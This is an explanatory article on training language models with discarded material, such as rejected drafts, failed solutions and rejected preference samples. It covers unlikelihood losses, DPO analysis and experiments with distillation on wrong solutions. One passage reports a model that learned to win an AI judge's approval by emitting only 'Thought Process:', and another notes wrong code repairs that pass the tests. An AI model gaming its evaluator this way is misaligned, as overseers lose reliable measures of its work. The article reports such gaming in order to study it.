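# What AI Models Learn from Material Its Creators Discarded

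## Discarded material and how it reaches a model

Discarded material is work that its maker, or someone choosing on the maker's behalf, decided not to use or publish. Writers put drafts aside, film-makers leave out most of their footage, and chemists fill notebooks with reactions that gave no product. Developers of large language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it) also generate discarded material when they train a model by having it answer the same question many times and keeping only some of the answers. They usually throw the rest away, but some researchers now train models on it. It is unclear whether a model trained this way learns to tell good work from bad or picks up the faults that led someone to discard the work.

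### Four kinds of discarded material

A rejected draft is an earlier version that the writer replaced. *See Orwell At Work* (Hurst, 2023) compares two openings of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In George Orwell's manuscript, "a million radios were striking thirteen"; in the printed book, it is the clocks. The draft then has Winston Smith talk to a porter about a broken lift. The published text covers the lift in two sentences and gives the space to the poster of Big Brother. Orwell replaced the draft because he found something better, though nothing in it was an error.

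An outtake is recorded material that the maker left out of the finished work. Claude Lanzmann collected more than 230 hours of footage for *Shoah*, his 1985 documentary about the Holocaust, and only about 21 hours of it appear in any of his films. McGlothlin, in *Claude Lanzmann’s ‘Shoah’ and Its Archive of Outtakes*, describes the unused interviews as very high in quality. Lanzmann evidently agreed, since he returned to the archive for several later documentaries. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum bought the outtakes from him in 1996, and its *Filmmaker Legacy* page lists 185 hours of interviews and 35 hours of location filming.

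A failed attempt is a try at a task that did not reach the required result. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solve mathematics problems, and automatically compared each final answer with a reference answer. Solutions that matched became positive examples, and the rest became negative examples, meaning training examples marked as wrong, failed or less good. Each solution is a trajectory, the full record of one attempt including its intermediate steps. Developers usually keep the trajectories that match and discard the rest, although many of the discarded ones contain valid reasoning up to an error. *ReflectRL* (2026) reports that developers also typically filter out failed attempts by stronger "expert" models.

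A rejected preference sample is the response an annotator did not choose when comparing two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives two replies to a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. The other sympathises, then suggests a single practice run. If an annotator prefers the sympathetic reply, the blunt one becomes the rejected sample, even though its advice is sound.

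### Reasons for discarding, and who decides

People discard work because it is wrong, weaker than an alternative, redundant, off-brief or private. Wrong work is faulty and weaker work is faulty only by comparison, but redundant, off-brief or private work may have nothing wrong with it. In a small example of discarding off-brief work, Tian and colleagues threw out every solution longer than 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), right or wrong, to keep only complete chains of reasoning.

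Discarded material rarely comes with the reason it was rejected, so how to interpret the rejection depends a good deal on who made it. An author chooses with the whole work in view, but Orwell's manuscript shows only what he changed, not why. Editors and selection committees choose for a particular venue. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) looked at 115 papers whose source files still held an unused style file from USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences. They found that 77% were published at venues that do not use that style, and about three-fifths of those venues were in the top rank. They cannot confirm that USENIX conferences had rejected the papers, but if they did, the rejections were weak evidence that the papers were bad.

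An annotator, usually someone employed to compare model outputs, chooses one reply over another. Both replies may be good, or both poor, and the choice partly reflects the annotator's taste.

An automatic checker applies the same test every time, so its errors follow patterns. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these errors. Checkers that use fixed rules to compare a mathematical answer with a reference rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one, for instance because the model wrote "0.5" where the reference has "1/2". *TinyV* (2025) audited 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. The checker had rejected correct responses to 40,000 of 95,000 distinct problems. *TinyV* attributes most of these errors to differences in language, formatting and notation. Tests that run a computer program tend instead to accept wrong programs.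 For 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

Rejected mathematics solutions include plenty of good work, and some bad code is never rejected. The collection that Tian and colleagues built may be an example of the first problem. They asked another model to name the error in each of 3,660 failed mathematics solutions, and it labelled 2,599 of them "Evaluation System", compared with 195 for logic and 27 for calculation. If the label means what its name suggests, most of these solutions failed because of the marking rather than the mathematics.

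### From the wastebasket to the training data

Much of what people discard never reaches a model. Brown University Library, which holds the manuscript of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, describes it as the only substantial manuscript that Orwell did not destroy.

Those that survive may reach a model through the public web, often without their authors noticing. The preprint server arXiv publishes scientific papers together with their source files. Authors write these files in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which a percent sign hides the rest of a line from the printed page but leaves it in the file. Pennekamp and colleagues analysed all 2.7 million submissions with available sources. They found hidden academic text (dropped paragraphs, alternative wordings and earlier versions of arguments) in 76% of them and informal notes between co-authors in 72%. In some hidden to-do items, co-authors admit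 weaknesses that the published paper does not disclose. The team estimates that at least 3.6% of the hidden comments unique to one paper contain sensitive information, a clear case of the private reason for discarding text. Models are not always trained on this hidden text, since some AI researchers first use a cleaning tool to strip most comments from the source files.

Developers also buy discards, including unused video from online creators, which costs $1 to $4 a minute according to The Japan Times (2025). Researchers sometimes record discards on purpose. For *ScholaWrite* (2025), ten graduate students wrote their papers with a browser extension that logged every keystroke. Each entry in the dataset pairs the text before an edit with the text after it and adds a label for the writer's intention, which Orwell's manuscript lacks. In one entry, "expct" becomes "aspect" and the label is fluency.

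Failed attempts and rejected preference samples arise during training, already in digital form and labeled as failed or rejected. This partly explains why so much of the research concerns them.

### How training changes a language model

A language model works on tokens. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of those before it:

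P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The program writes by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make some continuations more probable and others less.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. The resulting model continues text well but answers questions poorly. When Lambert gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences.

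Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which a model learns to reproduce given examples. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes SFT as maximising the probability of the given output for its input. The model usually learns to predict only the answer, using the prompt as context.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model writes answers, and training makes each answer more or less likely according to its score. Researchers call examples on-policy when the current version of the model being trained produced them.

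In mathematics, the score can come from a checker. For qualities that no rule captures, developers collect preference pairs, each made up of a better response to a prompt (the chosen response) and a worse one (the rejected response). They use many of these pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses by quality. In the usual design, the gap between two scores gives the predicted chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%. RL can then use these scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons, as the introductory guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains.

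### Four uses of one clumsy sentence

Suppose a model gets the question "Why did the trains stop?" and an editor has tightened somebody's answer:

- Draft: *The reason why the trains stopped is because there was snow.*
- Revision: *The trains stopped because of snow.*

Both begin with "The", so they part at the second word. Say that the model currently gives "reason" a probability of 20% there, and "trains" 30%. (The numbers are invented.)

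The simplest way to use the draft is to **imitate** it by running SFT with the draft as the target. The probability of "reason" might rise to 25%, and "is because" becomes more likely further on. Other words must become less likely in turn, probably including "trains". The model gets no signal that an editor struck the sentence out. But the draft is right about the snow, and the model practises that too. Tian and colleagues trained on failed mathematics in this way, leaving in the wrong answers without a warning.

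A developer can also train the model to **imitate the discarded draft with a label**. The developer puts "wordy" in the prompt before the draft and "tight" before the revision, then trains the model on both. The model learns different probabilities for each label, so "reason" becomes likely after "wordy" and unlikely after "tight". Once the model is in use, the developer always asks for "tight". *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier work that marked mistakes during training or put a prefix on each failed trajectory. The method depends on the model keeping the two styles apart. Since the same parameters produce both, some wordiness could carry over into the "tight" output.

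To **penalise** the draft is to lower its probability, either through a low score in RL or through unlikelihood training. Unlikelihood training adds a term to the loss (the quantity that training reduces) that lowers the probability of specified unwanted text. If the probability of "reason" falls from 20% to 10%, the penalty doesn't determine which words gain those ten points, so they could go to another clumsy opening instead of "trains".

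RL reduces this problem by sampling several attempts and comparing each one's score with the group's average. In a common method called GRPO, if one attempt in four passes the checker, the average score is 0.25, so the successful attempt is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below (the method then rescales these numbers). Training makes the successful attempt more likely and the failures less likely. If all four fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group.

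Finally, a developer can **compare** the draft with its revision by using them as a preference pair. Training then raises the revision's probability relative to the draft's. Both sentences mention trains and snow, so the shared content largely cancels out, leaving every difference the editor made, including length. The draft has eleven words and the revision six, so from this pair alone a model could as easily learn to prefer short answers as the change the editor intended.

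Two related practices use discarded material without training on it directly. In one, a stronger model corrects a failed attempt, and a weaker model learns to imitate the correction. In the other, a user includes bad examples in the prompt as a warning. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* notes that it depends on how well the model already reasons and follows instructions.

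How discarded material is used in training also affects how much a mistaken rejection matters. For example, a checker might reject the correct answer "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2". Training a model to imitate "0.5" does no harm, but penalising it pushes the model away from a correct answer. Training the model to prefer "1/2" to "0.5" teaches a preference about notation that may be mistaken for one about mathematics.

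### Two hypotheses

One hope is that discarded material teaches a model to judge quality. If so, a model trained on it should rank unseen work more accurately than an otherwise identical model trained without it. Given a new draft and its revision, without labels, it should pick the revision more often. It should also produce better work. A different judge from the one used in training has to assess that work, because a model can learn to win a judge's approval without improving. Gupta and Joshi report an extreme case in which a model was trained using another language model's verdicts. Eventually, 94% of its outputs consisted only of "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve openings like that.

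One worry is that a model trained on discarded drafts picks up their flaws. This can be tested by choosing a specific fault in advance and counting how often it appears. If the worry is correct and the drafts are full of "the reason why … is because", the trained model should use that construction more often than a comparison model when writing on new subjects. A general drop in quality would not be enough evidence, because too little training or badly chosen examples could also cause it. The test cannot be used when the discards have no particular fault, as with Lanzmann's interviews.

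These predictions are compatible. A model ranks by comparing two finished texts but writes by choosing one token at a time, and training can change the two abilities by different amounts or in different directions. A model might prefer the revision in nine out of ten unseen pairs and still write "the reason why" twice as often as it did before training. It might also give more correct answers on average but word them worse.

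## What the mathematics says about training on discarded examples

The mathematics adds little about training a model to imitate discarded examples. The effects of penalizing those examples, or comparing them with others, are less predictable because any probability taken from one text must go to other texts. Most of the results below concern which texts gain probability, and how strongly a method keeps lowering the probability of unwanted text once the model rarely produces it.

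### Penalties with and without a limit

A language model first computes a raw score for every token, called a logit. It then converts the logits z into probabilities p with the softmax function:

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Researchers compare two losses by calculating how far one training step would move each logit if the logits could move independently. In a real model, the logits all depend on the same parameters, so they cannot. Several of the results below do not account for this.

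The unlikelihood loss began as a cure for repetition. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, found that when their model always picked the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. They added a term to the usual training loss for each unwanted token with probability p:

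unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − p)

The term is zero when the model gives an unwanted token zero probability, and it grows as that probability approaches one. In one version, the unwanted tokens were those already used in the passage, apart from the true next token. In another, the model continued a passage itself and the loss penalised tokens in repeated sequences, which made the negative examples on-policy. Neither version used anyone's discarded drafts.

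A more obvious way to penalise a word is to run SFT backwards and minimise log p. The gradient with respect to the word's own logit gives a downward push of p for the unlikelihood loss and 1 − p for minimising log p. For a word that is already rare, the difference is large. At p = 0.01, the pushes are 0.01 and 0.99. The table also includes a third option, minimising p itself, which matters in the next part.

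| What training minimises | Push at p = 0.01 | Push at p = 0.50 | Push at p = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| log p | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| −log(1 − p) | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| p | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |

Minimising log p pushes hardest on words that the model has almost stopped using, and it has no stopping point because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero. A fixed file of discarded answers would keep producing nearly full-strength updates long after the model had stopped writing anything like them. Those updates change parameters that the model uses for everything else, which helps explain why unbounded penalties can damage a model. The unlikelihood loss fades as p approaches zero, but it has a drawback for some discarded material. If a rejected sentence contains a word that any sentence would need in that position, the loss pushes against that word with nearly full force.

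Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) note in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* that later researchers used unlikelihood training against contradictions as well as repetition. They also point out that somebody has to construct the negative examples, which is awkward for a fault such as toxicity, where a classifier may give a single score to a whole passage. They therefore added reinforcement learning, with a reward that fell as repetition rose.

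The CRINGE loss, which Leonard Adolphs and colleagues introduced in 2022, supplies a replacement for the unwanted token. For each token in a bad passage, it draws an alternative from the model's own top-ranked tokens and trains the model to score the alternative higher:

CRINGE loss = −log[ exp(z_alt) / (exp(z_alt) + exp(z_bad)) ]

The bad token's logit falls by p_bad / (p_bad + p_alt), and the alternative's rises by the same amount. If the bad token has probability 0.01 and the alternative 0.30, each logit changes by about 0.03, so this loss also has less effect as the bad token becomes rare. But the alternative's logit rises whether or not that token is correct, and it may be just as wrong as the bad one.

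### Where the probability goes

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) analyses a kind of RL in which a checker scores each answer +1 or −1. It splits the training signal into the +1 part and the −1 part, and studies the effect of the −1 part alone. Every token in a failed answer receives the same penalty.

Take one position in a failed answer, where the model wrote token y. The loss to be minimised is p_y, the probability of that token. Differentiating the softmax function gives

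∂p_y/∂z_y = p_y(1 − p_y)

∂p_y/∂z_v = −p_y p_v, for every other token v

Training moves each logit against its derivative, so one unit step changes the penalised token's logit by −p_y(1 − p_y) and the logit of every other token v by +p_y p_v. This increase is proportional to p_v, so a token gains more if the model already gave it a higher probability.

Suppose that four words are possible and the model wrote A, in an answer that the checker rejected:

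| Word | Before | Change in logit | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (penalised) | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.15 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.15 | +0.075 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.05 | +0.025 | 0.05 |

The last column is each old probability multiplied by the exponential of its logit change, then divided by the sum of the four results so that they add up to one. A loses about nine percentage points. B gains nearly seven of them, C gains two, and D gains less than half a point.

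If B is the right word, the penalty has worked well. If D is right, the penalty has mostly promoted another mistake, and B's lead over D has grown from 6 to 1 to almost 7 to 1. A penalty shifts probability to words that were already likely, and it carries no information about which word is right. It can therefore make a good second choice more likely, but it can't teach the model a standard it lacks. Zhu and colleagues similarly describe the method as refining a model's existing knowledge rather than adding new behaviour.

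That is still better than spreading probability indiscriminately. Developers sometimes add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping probabilities spread out, and Zhu and colleagues derive its effect for comparison. On the same four words, it would change the logits by about −0.22, +0.02, +0.11 and +0.09. The entropy bonus raises the logit of the unlikely D about five times as much as B's, whereas the penalty raises B's six times as much as D's.

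Naming the right word changes the result far more. The full loss of Welleck and colleagues combines the unlikelihood term with the ordinary SFT term for the true next word. If B is the true word and the two terms have equal weight, the logit changes in this example are −1 for the wrong word, +1 for B and 0 for the other two. An editor's revision supplies the right word, but a checker's rejection doesn't.

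The penalty p_y(1 − p_y) also has little effect on much of the sound text in a failed solution, such as ordinary grammar. When the model is very confident of a token, 1 − p_y is close to zero, so the penalty barely changes that token's probability. This protection doesn't extend to valid but unusual steps.

Zhu and colleagues trained with a slightly different loss from the one they analyse, dividing each token's probability by the probability it had when the model wrote the answer. On the first step, this makes the push 1 − p_y, the same as for minimising log p, and doubles all the logit changes in the four-word example. Two safeguards remain. Because the examples are on-policy, a word with probability 0.01 is sampled and penalised only about once in a hundred tries. A clipping rule also stops the push on a token once its probability has fallen by a fifth within an update round. A fixed file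 of old rejected answers lacks the first safeguard, because training repeats every example on each pass.

The derivation also assumes that the logits move freely and that the model's second choice is sensible. Zhu and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics before this training. Even these models performed noticeably worse after hundreds of steps of training with penalties alone.

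### The DPO loss and its optimum

Unlike a bare penalty, DPO indicates a direction. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

averaged over all the pairs. The model being trained is π, and π_ref is the reference model, a fixed copy of it from the start of training. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Before training, the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If the chosen response then doubles in probability and the rejected one halves, the loss falls to 0.22 with β = 1 but only to 0.63 with β = 0.1. A small β thus lets the model travel further from the reference before the loss is satisfied. Developers commonly set it between 0.03 and 0.1, according to Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters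 in Data for DPO?*.

Pan and colleagues worked out where this loss would lead with unlimited data and perfect training. Let π_w be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and π_l the distribution of rejected ones. The loss is lowest when

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × [π_w(y)/π_l(y)]^(1/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The result does not require people's preferences to follow the usual formula that turns a gap in scores into a chance of being preferred.

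Take three possible responses, with β = 1:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chosen data | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Rejected data | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Chosen ÷ rejected | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Reference × ratio | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Optimum | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

The trained model would give response 1 in 74% of cases, although it makes up 60% of the chosen data. SFT on the chosen data would give it in 60%. The extra 14 percentage points come from the rejected data, where response 1 is rare.

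Pan and colleagues conclude from the formula that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, but the formula doesn't set a general ceiling at the level of the chosen data. In the example, changing only the rejected data moved response 1 from 0.60 to 0.74. They note that the optimum is exactly the chosen distribution in the special case where β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, which would put response 1 back at 0.60.

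There is a better argument for the other conclusion, that the quality of the rejected responses often matters little. Suppose that the reference model gives four responses equal probability and the chosen data contain them in the proportions 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01. Whether the proportions in the rejected data are 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 or 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the trained model gives the first response a probability of about 0.60 and the second about 0.38. The chosen data have already nearly excluded the two bad responses, so it hardly matters which of them is more common in the rejected data.

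The argument fails for responses that are rare in both the chosen and the rejected data, because the formula depends on ratios and not on amounts. Suppose, with the reference model from the table, that a third response makes up 2% of the chosen data and 0.2% of the rejected data, while the other two make up 60% and 38% of the chosen data and 50% and 49.8% of the rejected data. The optimal model then gives the third response a probability of 71%. In a dataset with a thousand pairs, that figure would be based on 20 chosen examples of the response and two rejected ones.

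A small β makes such effects extreme. At β = 0.1, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power, and response 1 in the table would end up above 99.9%. The same applies to incidental features such as length. Suppose that 60% of the answers an editor chooses are short, compared with 40% of those the editor rejects, and that the reference model writes short and long answers equally often. The optimum then has 69% short answers at β = 1 and 99.97% at β = 0.1. Developers normally stop training long before this point, so the formula is a better guide to the direction in which training moves a model than to where the model ends up.

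Two assumptions behind the formula rarely hold for discarded material. The first is that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently. A revision depends heavily on its draft, and the best and worst of several attempts also depend on each other when a developer selects them from the same set. The second is that each response appears among both the chosen and the rejected examples. Preference datasets often have only one pair for each prompt, which makes the ratio infinite for the chosen response, zero for the rejected one, and zero divided by zero for every other response.

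Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, turned the question around and asked what the rejected data should look like if a developer wants to reach a particular target π*. They assume that the chosen responses come from the reference model itself, which is roughly true when developers have first run SFT on those responses. The ideal rejected distribution is then

π_l(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × [π_ref(y)/π*(y)]^β

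This agrees with the formula of Pan and colleagues when the chosen and reference distributions are the same. If the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the target probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and β = 1, the ideal rejected data contain the responses in the proportions 0.30, 0.37 and 0.33. The response the developer most wants would make up 30% of the rejects, or 48% at β = 0.1, just under its 50% share of the reference model's output. On this account, ideal discards are slightly worse than the chosen work on average, and many are good. The formula isn't a practical recipe, since the developer must already know the target distribution to use it.

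### Rejected responses that carry no information

Some developers collect a fixed set of good responses and pair each with whatever the model currently writes, automatically treating the model's response as the rejected one. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO on such pairs is nearly the same as SFT on the good responses.

The proof starts from the direction in which DPO moves the parameters:

β × σ(r_l − r_w) × [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)]

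Here r_w and r_l stand for the two β log[π/π_ref] terms in the loss, and ∇log π(y) is the change in the parameters that raises the probability of y fastest. When β is small, both r terms are close to zero and the middle factor is close to one half. The update is then about β/2 times the difference in the square brackets.

The first part of that difference is the SFT update for the chosen response. The second part averages to zero when the rejected responses are the model's own samples. Consider a model that writes response 1 with probability 0.7 and response 2 with probability 0.3. In 70% of cases, response 1 is penalised, which lowers its logit by 0.3. In the other 30%, response 2 is penalised, which raises the logit of response 1 by 0.7. The average change in that logit is −0.21 + 0.21 = 0. On average, the full update is therefore SFT on the chosen responses, plus a weaker term that holds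 the model near the reference.

Intuitively, because nobody has judged the rejected responses, they are a fair sample of everything the model writes, good and bad, so penalising them all equally doesn't favour any kind of response. The theorem does not cover attempts that a checker has marked as wrong. Those are a biased sample of the model's output, and penalising them does shift probability, as in the four-word example.

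The approximation behind the theorem is less accurate for long responses, even at the usual values of β. If each token in a 200-token chosen response becomes 10% more probable than under the reference model, the response's log-probability rises by 19. At β = 0.1, r_w is then 1.9. If r_l is still near zero, the middle factor is 0.13, while the straight-line approximation in the proof gives 0.03. The model's own samples also no longer cancel exactly, because the factor now varies from pair to pair. Pan and colleagues nevertheless found that the two methods gave similar results in practice.

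### How the rejected response can dominate

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reaches an apparently opposite conclusion, that rejected responses have too much influence. It analyses the DPO loss for a single pair, which depends, apart from fixed quantities, only on π(y_w)/π(y_l), the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's. Training can raise this ratio without limit by pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero, even if the chosen response's probability also falls.

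They illustrate the problem with a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected response 0.1. Compare two possible outcomes of training, using β = 1:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Everything else | DPO loss | Bounded-DPO loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Outcome A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Outcome B | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.799 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

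Most people would prefer outcome A, in which the good response's probability has doubled. But DPO's loss is much lower for outcome B, in which the good response's probability has halved and 80% of the total probability has gone to responses nobody has compared.

To remove this possibility, Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO. It replaces π(y_l) in the ratio with a mixture of the trained model and the reference:

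π_mix(y_l) = λπ(y_l) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l)

With λ = 0.5, the recommended value, the mixture in this example cannot fall below 0.05. Eliminating the rejected response can therefore improve the ratio by at most a factor of two, and any further improvement must come from the chosen response. Under the new loss, outcome B is slightly worse than not training at all.

Bounded-DPO also has a proven lower limit on the chosen response's probability. If the loss never rises during training, the chosen response keeps at least (1 − λ) times its original probability. This follows because a loss no higher than at the start means that π(y_w)/π_mix(y_l) is at least π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l), and π_mix(y_l) is at least (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l). In the example, the chosen response could still fall from 0.4 to 0.2, so the limit prevents a collapse but doesn't ensure an improvement. The theorem covers a dataset with one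 pair, whereas real training works through small batches of pairs, and the loss regularly rises along the way. For that one pair, the best possible solution under Bounded-DPO gives the chosen response a probability of 1, and no developer wants a model that can write only one answer.

An older remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss. Cho and colleagues object that the SFT term dominates. With β = 0.1 and an SFT weight of 1, both common settings, it pushes up the chosen response's probability at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. The comparison with the rejected response then contributes little, and the model can drift from the reference model.

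Their argument shows that the DPO loss permits outcome B, but not that training leads to it. If each complete response is treated as a single item with its own free logit, the DPO update raises the chosen response's logit, lowers the rejected response's by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged, so the chosen response always gains probability. If its probability falls in practice, the cause must be something this simplification omits, and shared parameters are the obvious candidate. A draft and its revision have most of their words in common, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the other's. Cho and colleagues saw both probabilities fall in a small Qwen model, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

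The same calculation shows a weakness in another theorem of Pan and colleagues, that a response missing from the preference data keeps the same probability after a DPO step. Its logit does stay the same in the simple picture, but its probability generally changes because all the probabilities must add up to one. If the model gives the rejected response 0.4 and the chosen one 0.1, lowering the rejected logit and raising the chosen one by half a unit each raises the total probability of all other responses from 0.50 to 0.55. Their practical advice still makes sense, since DPO has no direct way to promote a good response that never appears in the data. But missing responses can gain probability indirectly, whether or not they are good.

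Researchers disagree about which half of the pair matters more partly because they analyze different cases. Pan and colleagues describe the best solution when the data cover every response, and Cho and colleagues describe the loss when the data contain one pair. Most collections of discarded material are closer to the second case.

### Learning from two weak teachers

A pair of examples can be useful even if both are worse than what the model already produces. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proves this for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes.

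Each input x is a list of d random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. A hidden direction θ* determines the correct label, which is 1 if x points to the same side as θ* and 0 otherwise. Every model is also a direction, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to θ*. The measure of quality is therefore the cosine of that angle, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses. A student with cosine α₀ learns from two teachers with cosines α_c and α_r, where α_c is larger. For every input, the better teacher's label counts as chosen and the worse teacher's as rejected. Either label may be wrong. The loss is a simplified relative of DPO's:

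L = −[log p(y_c | x) − log p(y_r | x)]

When the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the student is not updated on that input. When they disagree, the update is x or −x, depending on which teacher output 1. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction θ_c − θ_r, with both teachers scaled to length one. The component of this movement towards θ* is proportional to α_c − α_r. Because α_c > α_r, this component is positive however bad the two teachers are.

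The movement also has a sideways part, made up of the teachers' errors, and this can hurt the student if it lines up with the student's own errors. The theorem therefore requires that

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × N

where N measures how far the teachers' sideways difference lines up with the student's. Two unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles, so N is usually tiny there. Geng and colleagues conclude that, in high enough dimensions, most pairs of unequal teachers can improve any given imperfect student.

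For example, a student with a cosine of 0.8 has an accuracy of about 80%, and teachers with cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 have accuracies of about 60% and 53%. The left side of the condition is then 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so N must be below 0.09. If the teachers' errors are random, N exceeds that limit for about 14% of teacher pairs in 100 dimensions and practically never in 10,000.

The improvement can be small. With unrelated errors and N = 0, this student's accuracy rises from 79.5% to at most 79.6%. More training then lowers it, because the updates never shrink and the teachers' errors accumulate. In the long run, the student would take on the direction θ_c − θ_r, whose accuracy is about 55%. Geng and colleagues therefore prove their result for a limited number of training steps and describe a "sweet spot" in the length of training.

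The student does much better if the teachers make the same kind of errors. If their sideways parts point in exactly the same direction, those parts cancel almost completely, and long training brings the student to about 94%, although neither teacher exceeds 60%. This extreme case goes beyond the theorem, but it suggests that a discarded draft is most useful alongside a version that differs from it in quality and little else. A writer's draft and revision come closer to this than two unrelated texts do.

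Language models differ from this setting in important ways. Their inputs are not random numbers, they choose among far more than two labels, and a single cosine can't capture their quality. The most doubtful assumption is probably that the student's errors are unrelated to its teachers'. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers often train one on the output of another, so a student may well share its teachers' mistakes. In that case N could be large even in a space with a huge number of dimensions. A better chosen response also doesn't guarantee improvement in practice. Geng and colleagues found that pairing a very large Qwen model's responses with those of two somewhat smaller ones made an 8-billion-parameter model worse.

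## Experiments that train models to imitate failed attempts

Developers often train a "student" model to reproduce correct solutions from a "teacher" model, which is usually stronger. Tian and colleagues trained students on wrong solutions, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning with no label, penalty or comparison to mark them as wrong. These students usually did better than students trained on correct solutions when tested outside the training subject. The result held for models of several sizes. However, most of the mathematics solutions classed as wrong were probably correct.

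### Better scores from rejected solutions

The teacher, Qwen3-8B, answered mathematics problems from OpenMathReasoning and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam that covers dozens of school and university subjects. Tian and colleagues took equal numbers of its correct and incorrect solutions from each source, for a total of 7,200 in mathematics and 17,400 for MMLU. The students were four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. One copy of each student trained on the correct half, another on the incorrect half and a third on both, for 20 passes through the data.

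The team then gave the students in-domain tests, which resemble the training material, and out-of-domain tests, which do not. Qwen2.5-7B had these average scores after training on mathematics:

| Training data | Mathematics (in-domain) | General reasoning | Planning and medicine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.95 | 44.49 | 43.03 |
| Correct only | 53.51 | 51.44 | 50.99 |
| Incorrect only | 53.48 | 66.19 | 55.40 |
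| Both | 52.66 | 65.60 | 55.17 |

Training on either half worked about equally well for mathematics, but training on the incorrect half gave scores almost 15 points higher on general reasoning. All five student models did better on general reasoning when trained on the incorrect half, by 12 points on average.

On mathematics itself, training on correct solutions gave slightly better results. Without the AMC, a test of only 40 problems, every student scored higher after correct solutions than after incorrect ones, by between 0.04 and 1.8 points. With the AMC included, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 74.08 after incorrect solutions and 72.01 after correct ones. Each model tried each AMC problem once, so four problems made a difference of ten points on that test.

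The effect was also much weaker in the other direction, when students trained on MMLU solutions took mathematics tests. Training on the incorrect half of the solutions led to scores only 2 points higher on average than training on the correct half, and to slightly lower scores for the two largest students.

### Were the solutions really wrong?

Tian and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label the failed mathematics solutions, and it gave most of them the label "Evaluation System". Their prompt lists two kinds of error under this label. "Incorrect Ground Truth" means the reference answer was wrong, and "Correct Answer Parsing Error" means the checker misread a right answer, so neither is a reasoning error. Formatting mistakes in the solution itself have a separate label, "Formal", which Gemini gave to only 57 solutions.

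If the labels are accurate, 71% of the "incorrect" mathematics solutions were rejected by mistake. Gemini may have attributed too many failures to the reference answer, since the mathematics was difficult and it had to choose a single cause for each failure. But even if a third of those attributions were wrong, nearly half of the "incorrect" solutions would still be sound, which would help explain why models learned mathematics so well from them.

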